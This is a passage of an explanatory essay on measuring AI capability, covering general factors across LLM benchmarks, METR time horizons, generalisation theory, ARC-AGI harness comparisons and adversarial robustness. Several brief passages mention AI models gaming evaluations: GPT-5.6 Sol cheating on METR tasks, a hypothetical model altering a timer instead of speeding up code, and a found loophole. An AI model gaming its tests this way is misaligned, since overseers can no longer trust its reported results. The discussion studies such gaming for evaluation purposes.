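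In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed those that were too similar or no longer available, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory, and expected to find those four abilities with a general factor above them. The data did not fit that structure, and instead showed a strong general factor and a weaker one that combined reading with specialised knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

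Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons for the difference. Their tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, so chance affected the scores less than it does in human testing. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test and omitted spatial reasoning, for example. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had already learned.

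More recent studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five benchmarks in the main analysis. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variation in scores.

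| Study | Data | Method | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis, revised after the expected structure failed | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | Exploratory factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Principal component analysis | 90% |
| Krakauer, allowing for release date | 19 models, 5 tests | Principal component analysis | 77% |

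These percentages are not directly comparable. Principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including variation specific to individual tests, which factor analysis is designed to separate out. A small set of similar tests also tends to produce a larger general factor than a varied one.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the general factor as developers began to specialise. The factor explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, and Krakauer describes conclusions from such small samples as provisional. A later figure of 64% comes from four models and four benchmarks. Krakauer also looked for a second factor, but in every analysis large enough to test, the result was no stronger than randomly shuffled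 scores would produce.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as one between broad knowledge and writing code. After removing the factor, Krakauer found that the 10 correlations between the benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. But removing the factor would produce almost the same average even if there were no trade-offs. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, with some above zero and others below. If the five scores vary equally, their correlations must average about −0.25. The pattern of individual correlations may still be informative. For instance, competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and writing code.

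### Why a common factor need not have a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes two things that people call general intelligence. One is the statistical regularity that test-takers who do well on some tests tend to do well on others. The other is a single capacity that causes this regularity, though the regularity can exist without such a capacity.

Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, shows how test scores can produce a general factor even when no single general ability exists. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and every test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6, which is higher than the usual correlation between human mental tests. Factor analysis of these scores would find a strong general factor.

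Language models' scores on different tests could be correlated for other reasons. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which would by itself make the scores correlate. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would be correlated in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, because older pupils tend to have bigger feet and know more words.

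Krakauer checked this last explanation by subtracting the general upward trend from each benchmark and comparing how far each model was above or below it. The general factor still explained 77% of the variation, so release date cannot be the full explanation. The check does not rule out explanations based on other differences between models released at the same time, such as their size or how much was spent on them.

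Kearns suspected that the general factor was largely a stand-in for model size. When the number of parameters was included as an influence on capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better, even after accounting for its complexity. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, however, the number of parameters explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor. They point out that other things also matter, including the amount and quality of training data. Even if size did explain the factor, it might do so by giving larger models a real general ability. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis cannot establish causation.

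A general factor also describes differences between models rather than what any one of them can do. If every model in a sample were capable of perfect addition, addition would contribute nothing to any factor, because the models' scores on it would not differ.

Researchers can still talk about abilities that nobody can observe directly. Burden points out that scientists often talk about unobservable things, for example when they say that gravity pulls objects down. In Burden's view, this is justified if people share an understanding of what the term means and have evidence that their tests measure it. People with rival theories can agree that models' scores rise and fall together, and calling the common factor "general capability" is harmless if the term only describes that pattern. If the term instead refers to whatever causes the pattern, it might turn out to refer to a model's size.

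### Human working time as a unit

A factor score of 1.5 means little to anyone who does not know which models and tests it came from. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The calculation resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from people's working times instead of the models' answers. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people need for each. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve to the results:

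P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. If h were two hours and k were 0.7, the model would complete about 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of sixteen-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon means that the model would fail about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, so nobody could rely on it to finish one. The two hours refers to the person's working time, not the model's.

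Human completion time is close to neutral between theories of intelligence. People who disagree about whether intelligence is efficient learning can still agree on how long an engineer took to fix a bug. Using human time also avoids having to time the models themselves, whose speed often depends on hardware and network delays, as Jo and Wilson note. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide who counts as skilled, since an engineer who knows a program well can fix it much faster than a newcomer. Human time can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. Counting every comma in a long book would take a person hours, but a simple program could do it almost instantly.

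Capability estimates also depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it had already warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

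Suppose a model is asked to make a program run faster but alters the timer instead. An employer would call this a failure. A strict operationalist who defined success as whatever the automatic grader accepts would have to call it a success. Harding and Sharadin might call it neither and discard the result, because altering the timer is arguably not an attempt to speed up the program. Counting such runs as failures lowers the time horizon, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out gives a figure in between.

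Choosing between these rules requires a clearer description of the task, including which methods are allowed, but does not seem to require a theory of intelligence. Writing that description is easy enough for the timer, but a resourceful model may find methods that nobody thought to forbid, and it is not always obvious whether they count as cheating. The airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found is one example.

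## Generalisation

METR's time horizons and the 80 right answers in the mathematics test each come from a particular set of tasks. Anyone who uses such results to predict how a system will do on other tasks assumes that its performance will generalise. How safe that assumption is depends on how the other tasks differ from the tested ones.

### New cases from the same source

In the simplest case the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Statisticians then speak of a model's expected error, which is its average error over all the cases that the source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out how a test score can serve as an estimate of it. They begin with the error on the test itself:

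R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of questions, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its right answer, and ℓ is a rule that gives each of the model's answers an error. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, a model that gets 80 out of 100 has a test error of 0.20. The expected error is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X and Y are a question and its answer drawn at random from the source, and E is the average over all such draws.

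Three conditions together justify using the test error as an estimate of the expected error. The test questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a safe answer to how many is enough, provided each answer's error lies between 0 and 1:

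P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 100 questions and 95% confidence, the margin ε is about 14 percentage points. This is wider than the 8-point margin of the usual interval (72% to 88%) because it holds for any model and any source of questions. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 questions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that weaker conditions can be enough, though the test sometimes has to be larger. For example, developers often try many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the best one, so the questions are no longer independent of the model they keep. If 1,000 programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will probably get about 66 right, although each has an expected score of 50. A tester who knows how the developer chose the model can allow for this with wider margins of error.

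Expected error is probably the closest to theory-neutral of all the things people mean by "generalise". It doesn't depend on what intelligence is, so supporters of Chollet and of Ng could calculate the same expected error from the same answers. Someone still has to write the answer key and decide how bad each mistake is, but those are decisions about the task.

The statistical definition also covers very little. A stored table of every two-digit sum has an expected error of zero on two-digit sums, even though it is never tested on a sum it doesn't already contain. Most benchmarks also aren't random draws from a larger collection. People write the questions, and nobody has a list of all school mathematics problems to draw from. A company could draw at random from last year's customer emails, but it would learn only how the model does on emails like those.

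### New kinds of case

Most people who ask whether a model generalises want to know about cases that differ from the test. There is a statistical result for this too. Suppose the test questions come from a distribution P and the questions the model will face come from another, P′. If each error lies between 0 and 1, then

|R_P′(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ d(P, P′)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any set of cases. If a tenth of next year's emails are of a type that the company has never received before, and the rest follow last year's pattern, the expected error can rise by at most 0.10.

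This result is useless for the AIME, the competition whose setters keep the arithmetic manageable. A version with large numbers would share no questions with the original, so the distance between them would be 1, and we would learn only that the error lies between 0 and 1. A test of translating poetry would be the same distance from the AIME by this measure.

To judge how close two questions are, we have to decide which differences between them matter. Changing the size of the numbers hardly affects a system that applies the right method and calculates accurately, but it greatly affects one that has memorised typical answers. The right measure of similarity therefore depends partly on how the system does the task, and people with different theories of intelligence often disagree about how it does.

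The no-free-lunch results show that even a very good learner needs some assumption about which cases are similar. Suppose four cards each have a 0 or a 1 on the back, and the first two are turned over and both show 1. One learner expects the pattern to continue and guesses 1 for the other two cards. A second learner expects it to reverse and guesses 0 for both. The table gives the number of correct guesses each learner makes for each possible pair of remaining cards.

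| Remaining cards | Learner who guesses 1, 1 | Learner who guesses 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all possible problems count equally and answers are scored only as right or wrong, every learner has the same average error on cases it has not seen. For example, if every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 counted equally, guessing 10 would do no better on average than guessing 58.

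Some learners can still be better than others at the problems people actually face. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible cases, and there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every case. Hardly any of those labellings has a description much shorter than the full list. The world seems to be far more orderly than a typical labelling, and a learner biased towards orderly patterns will usually beat one that isn't. The results also do not invalidate the statistical estimate of expected error, since a tester who draws questions at random does not need to know why a finished model does well on them.

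Anyone who says one system generalises better than another, without qualification, is assuming that some problems count more than others. Legg and Hutter make this assumption when they give simple environments more weight, and Chollet makes it when he restricts his measure to the human range of tasks. But the assumption doesn't have to come from a theory of intelligence. For example, a shop that forecasts its sales may know from experience that they are similar from one December to the next.

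Even researchers who study language use "generalisation" to mean many different things. In 2023 Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues classified more than 700 experiments on generalisation in language processing. Some tested whether a model could combine familiar elements in new ways, some whether it could handle new grammatical structures, tasks, languages or subject areas, and some whether it had relied on accidental patterns in its training data. The taxonomy also separates changes in the questions from changes in the right answers. For instance, a new budget can change the right answer to a question about the rate of income tax, even if the question's wording stays the same.

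The taxonomy also classifies changes by the stage of development at which they occur. A problem may be new compared with the small set of examples that a developer used for final adjustments, but not compared with the vast body of text used at the start. Outsiders often cannot inspect that text, so they can only assume that their test cases are new. A model might do as well as before on a Spanish translation of the 100 mathematics questions but badly once the numbers get large, so the claim that it generalises would be true of the first change but not the second.

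### Problems that are new to the developer

Chollet adds that it matters to whom a problem is new. Suppose two robots each open a door with a latch that neither has met before. The first follows a routine that its developer wrote for latches of this type, while the second works out the latch by trying things. Both have handled a new situation, but the first robot's developer had solved the problem beforehand. *On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore distinguishes the ability to handle situations that are new to the system from developer-aware generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

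The distinction is easy to understand without accepting Chollet's account of intelligence as efficient learning, but much of the reason to care about it comes from that account. Someone who wants a robot that opens doors may not care whether the robot or its developer worked out how to open the latch. The distinction can also be hard to apply. The developer of a language model may not know everything in the model's training data, and "encountered" again raises the question of similarity. For example, it is unclear whether a latch counts as new if the developer had foreseen a slightly different one.

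The ARC-AGI benchmarks put the idea into practice. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games. The games require only the kind of knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, and ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that nobody can memorise them. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a player takes, to measure how much experience of the game the player needed. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles.

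Hiding the games keeps the specific problems new, but developers could still invent thousands of puzzles in the style of the public ones and train a model on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, concludes that the reasoning performance of leading models still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject. It adds that this had produced new forms of benchmark contamination, in which test material influences a model's training.

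Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed 37.6% as the best verified result for a commercial model. A year later a contest entry reached 91.25%, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The two figures come from different test conditions, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built for the competition. The winning system had to infer rules it had never seen, but its developers knew that the test would consist of grid puzzles and designed it accordingly. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the system could handle a kind of problem they had not foreseen.

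A benchmark becomes less novel as developers study it, even if nobody leaks a question. ARC Prize has responded by changing the format. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Even when the games are new, testers have to decide how much help a system may have in remembering them, and this can greatly affect its score. Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long records. In September 2026 ARC Prize published scores with both harnesses at every reasoning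 setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra did far better than at any setting with the standard harness. The most natural explanation is that Astra could work out the games but lost track of its conclusions when it had only its notes. But the adapter changes two things at once, and these figures don't separate their effects. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run with the standard harness.

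ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness. OpenAI, writing about the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, argued that testers should use the features its customers use. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

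Both scores estimate expected performance on games of this kind, one for each set of conditions. Which of them measures generalisation in a more interesting sense depends on the account of intelligence:

- Someone who cares about useful performance would choose 99.9%, since customers can use the model with its memory features.
- A supporter of Chollet has reason to accept it too. The adapter manages memory in a general way and does not seem to contain any knowledge of these games. With it, Astra at its "max" setting took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But that supporter would also want to know whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, and neither score reveals this.
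- Hendrycks and colleagues might regard summaries of earlier play as another "capability contortion", in which case 99.9% hides a weakness that 62.7% exposes. Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information, so they would have less reason to object.
- For Wang, intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Having to choose a few notes to keep resembles that situation, which favours the standard harness, although the adapter run used less money.

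Later models show similar gaps. Faisal reports on the technology news site Paktechstan that, in results ARC Prize released in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The two models were about 20 points apart with the standard harness but 2.5 points apart with an adapter, where both were close to the maximum. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it.

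ARC Prize called Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization", which implies at least that Astra can handle hidden games of the same general type. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed but expected many problems with open-ended tasks. Extending the result to such tasks would require evidence that they draw on the same abilities as the games. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, all of which a scientist also needs. But exploring a small game by pressing buttons may have little in common with choosing which experiment to run.

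### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a distribution that sets how much each task counts. The formula resembles the one for expected error, with whole tasks in place of single questions.

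Generality in this sense means breadth, not the ability to handle the unfamiliar. A system trained on every task in Q could get a perfect score without encountering anything new. Dhar and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that they do not mean generalisation in the learning theorists' sense.

Dhar and colleagues argue that people who test for intelligence tend to assume that a good system performs well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). They think evaluation needs only generality. They report that models which do better on ARC-AGI are not always the ones people prefer in LMArena, where users compare models' answers. They also argue that overlap between tasks can explain why performance on them is correlated, much as Thomson's sampling theory does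 for human tests. If so, a tester gains nothing by adding intelligence to the explanation.

A thought experiment about three engineers who each design a robot athlete is meant to show that generality does not depend on the other two assumptions. The first engineer aims for good average performance at handball, badminton and polo. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the tasks that matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but none exists because the sports make incompatible demands.

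However, the first engineer succeeds only because polo was on the list. If the robot then had to swim, its high average would not guarantee that it could. The second engineer's mistake was to choose the wrong tasks, and the first engineer had to choose tasks too. Dhar and colleagues say that testers need a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the test, but no permanent list of core tasks. This is an advantage when tasks change, but testers still have to decide what the sample should represent.

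If generality is defined as a weighted average of task scores, the choice of weights can determine which system is more general. Suppose system C scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while system D scores 0.6 on both. If the first task has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, C's generality is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and D's is 0.60. If the weights are swapped, C's falls to 0.48 and D's stays at 0.60. People who disagree about which task matters more can therefore disagree about which system is more general, even if they accept the definition and all four scores.

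Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average is not enough. Two systems can have the same average although one fails on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also want testers to plot a model's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h, and to measure how widely its successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, Γ = 1/S

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. A high Γ means that successes are concentrated in a narrow band of difficulty, and Dhar and colleagues call Γ "a direct measure of generality". But a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none harder has a Γ of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has a Γ of only about 1.2, even though it can do everything the first system can and more. Γ therefore cannot replace a measure of how difficult a task the system can manage, though it may be informative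 alongside one.

Difficulty also needs a definition. Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources required to solve a task, but those depend on the solver. METR's use of human working time has the same problem.

They also claim that testing on several tasks gives much stronger guarantees about performance on unseen ones. In their final formula, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), where n is the number of tasks and m is the number of questions per task. This seems too optimistic, because the formula leaves out a term from an earlier step in their proof that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a model's true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a tester picks four tasks at random. The standard error of the average will be at least 0.2/√4 = 0.1, even with a million questions per task, because more questions only reduce the uncertainty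 about those four tasks.

### Weighting tasks by use

A defender of generality could weight tasks by how often people request them. If 70% of a company's requests are for translation and 30% are for tax advice, then 0.7 and 0.3 are the right weights for that company, and finding them doesn't require a theory of intelligence. This method works well for a buyer with a particular job in mind.

For general-purpose models, people have to choose a broader population. The Vals Index combines a model's scores across industries, weighting each industry by its share of US economic output. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.90% on it, Claude Opus 5.5 66.97% and GPT-6 Astra 63.13%. Argon leads Astra on this index but trails it on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, 49.8% to 62.7%. People can understand the Vals figures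 and check the weights whatever their theory of intelligence. But a different country's economy would give different weights, and economic output leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a relative.

Records of actual use have a further problem, because what people ask for depends on what the system already does well. Suppose system C scores 0.9 on translation and 0.3 on tax advice, and its customers want both equally often. C's weighted score is 0.60. Many customers notice the bad tax advice and stop asking for it, until 90% of requests are for translation. C's score is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, although it has not improved at anything. Weighting tasks by what people would ask for if the system were good at everything would avoid this, but no record contains that information.

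How often a task comes up is also a poor guide to how much it matters. A model might handle a thousand requests for recipes for every one about a suspected overdose. Requests could be weighted by what is at stake, but people would have to agree on the stakes. A usage-weighted score also gives no weight to tasks that nobody has yet given to any model, so it cannot show how a system would handle the kind of problem Chollet most wants to test.

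## Robustness

A good average score across many tasks can hide how badly a system handles small changes. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a program that detected diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. When researchers tried it in clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of the lighting. The program was not robust to that change in lighting, but it might have been robust to a new brand of camera, so anyone checking whether a system is "robust" first needs to know which kind of change is meant.

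### Four things to specify

In ordinary speech, "robust" describes a single thing, such as a coffee machine that generally works. Freiesleben and Grote argue that in machine learning it describes a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A claim of robustness also needs a domain, which is the range of changes that count, and a tolerance, which is how far the target may move. In slightly simplified notation, the target T is robust if

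d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D

Here Tₘ is the target when the modifier is m, D is the domain, d measures how much the target changes, and α is the tolerance. For the eye program, the target could be accuracy, the modifier lighting, and the domain every level of lighting found in the clinics. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points. If accuracy falls from 90% to 89% in most of the clinics and to 80% in one, the program is not robust, because the change must stay within the tolerance throughout the domain.

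Robustness concerns how a system's performance changes when conditions change. Every change in the domain counts equally, however rare it is, whereas expected error is an average. Robustness is also relative to how the system performed under its original conditions. A program that guesses at random will guess about as well whatever the lighting, so its accuracy is perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote therefore think it makes sense to ask about robustness only once a system generalises well under its original conditions.

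They also distinguish robustness from generalisation to new kinds of case, because the latter doesn't specify which new cases count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This difference seems less important, since anyone could add those details to a claim about generalisation. But their definition of robustness also covers targets other than performance, such as the explanation a system gives for its decision. In practice, people often conflate the two ideas. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises evaluators for mostly measuring robustness with the same task scores they use for generalisation.

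### Small changes to an input

The most studied kind of robustness concerns small changes to a single input. A classifier f is robust at an input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in Δ

where δ is a change to the input and Δ, the perturbation set, contains all the changes that count. Usually Δ is every change whose size is at most some number ε, but there are several ways to measure size.

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, calculates the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. At the input (2, 0), the score is 6. If the total (Euclidean) change can be at most 1, the change that lowers the score the most is (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers it by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The score is then 1, so the answer is still "yes". If each number can instead change by up to 1 separately, both can fall by 1, which lowers the score by 7 to −1 and changes the answer to "no".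 The classifier is therefore robust at this input under the first perturbation set but not under the second.

The choice of set can change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a second classifier uses the score 5.5x₁ − 5, which is also 6 at (2, 0). Because x₂ doesn't affect this score, the classifier's answer stays the same under any change smaller than about 1.09, whichever way we measure size. The first classifier's answer stays the same under total changes of up to 1.2 but separate changes of only up to about 0.86. The first classifier is therefore more robust than the second to total changes but less robust to separate ones.

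The use of the classifier might determine which measure is right, though the mathematics does not. If the two numbers are coordinates on a map, and a reported position could be wrong by up to 1 kilometre in any direction, the limit on total change is appropriate. If they are readings from two instruments, each accurate to within 1 unit, it is appropriate to limit the change in each number separately.

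To score a system on many inputs, researchers put the worst permitted change into the formula for expected error:

R_Δ(f) = E[max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y)], where the maximum is over every δ in Δ

Adversarial training is meant to reduce this quantity by training the system on altered inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack program searched for harmful changes while keeping the change to each colour value within a limit. The limit is written as a fraction, with 1/255 equal to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

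| Largest change to any value | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the adversarially trained system is robust to this attack at 3/255 but not at 8/255. The system with ordinary training is more accurate on unaltered pictures. The accuracies under attack could be too high, because the definition covers every permitted change and a better attack might find harmful changes that this one missed.

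### Conditions of use and an adversary's means

The conditions of use often determine the perturbation set. Freiesleben and Grote discuss a program that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. A hospital group with several types of X-ray machine should test it on images from all of them. The tolerance also depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less change in a system that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

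If someone may attack the system, the set should contain every change the attacker can make to the input. Researchers have placed a coloured patch in a scene to disrupt the software that self-driving cars use to track motion. A patch changes a few pixels a lot, so a test that limits every pixel to a change of 8/255 would exclude it. By contrast, an epidemiologist who uses machine learning to estimate the spread of a virus may have no adversary.

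Sometimes people also have to decide whether a change should affect the answer. Freiesleben and Grote mention a program that diagnosed pneumonia partly by using details such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. Adding or removing a hook shouldn't change the diagnosis, because the hook has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. That judgement requires some medical knowledge but no theory of intelligence.

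### Adversarial examples

Many studies of image classifiers use human perception as the standard. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system give a wrong answer. People usually don't notice the change. For example, a photograph may still look like a dog to everyone while the system labels it a cat.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such failures occur because the systems respond to real patterns in the data, whereas researchers had tended to regard them as oddities of the systems. The paper defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each picture, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if E[y·f(x)] is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if it still tends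 to agree after the worst change in Δ. A feature can be useful without being robust, and training for accuracy alone does not penalize a system for using such features.

To test this, they took the training photographs from CIFAR-10, chose a wrong class for each, and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class. They then gave each photograph that class as its label, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection seemed mislabelled. They trained new classifiers on this collection and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

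When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% right. In a harder version, every photograph from a given class received the same wrong label, so relying on the visible content would consistently lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have contained information that helps classify real photographs, even though people could not see it.

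Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because the systems fail under a notion of similarity that people selected. If the task is to say what people see in a picture, labeling an altered photograph of a dog as a cat is a mistake. If the task is to use whatever patterns predict the label, the system did what its training rewarded. Arguably, the photograph is of a dog whatever anyone sees in it, which would make the answer false, but the system relied on a pattern that does go with cats in unaltered photographs.

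Human perception may also be a less clear standard than it seems. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most images.

### Later work on the claim

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the usefulness of features only on systems that learn from labelled pictures. They added three methods that don't use labels, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of a picture. For each method, they compared systems trained on one type of feature with systems trained on the original pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, systems trained on robust features kept 79.1% of the original performance, and those trained on non-robust features kept 30.7%. Li and colleagues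 call the non-robust features shortcuts that work for a particular method of learning. This is good evidence that non-robust features are less widely useful, but concluding that they are not "real" requires accepting that a real feature should be useful to many kinds of learner.

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the main result of Ilyas and colleagues but found that it does not explain every adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, it probably exploited a pattern in the data. If the copies were almost unaffected, it probably exploited a blind spot in the original classifier, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. With changes of at most 1/255, bugs made up between 23.1% and 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary classifier, depending on how strictly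 they defined "almost unaffected". At 8/255 there were hardly any. The two results are compatible, because Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes. However, the size of the allowed changes affects which kind of weakness a tester finds.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests superposition as another possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 of them each add 0.01 to the signal for "cat", the total is 1, which may be enough to change the answer.

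In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks easier and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to attacks but has not been shown to be necessary. The two explanations may also be connected, since Elimadi (2026) found in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training made small artificial networks drop exactly the features designed to be non-robust.

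Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the mechanism. These researchers disagree about why a given classifier changes its answer under a given perturbation set, but they can all agree that it does, and a claim about robustness doesn't depend on the reason.

### Rewording questions for language models

Sentences have no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images. Researchers usually allow changes that preserve a sentence's meaning, so they must decide which changes do.

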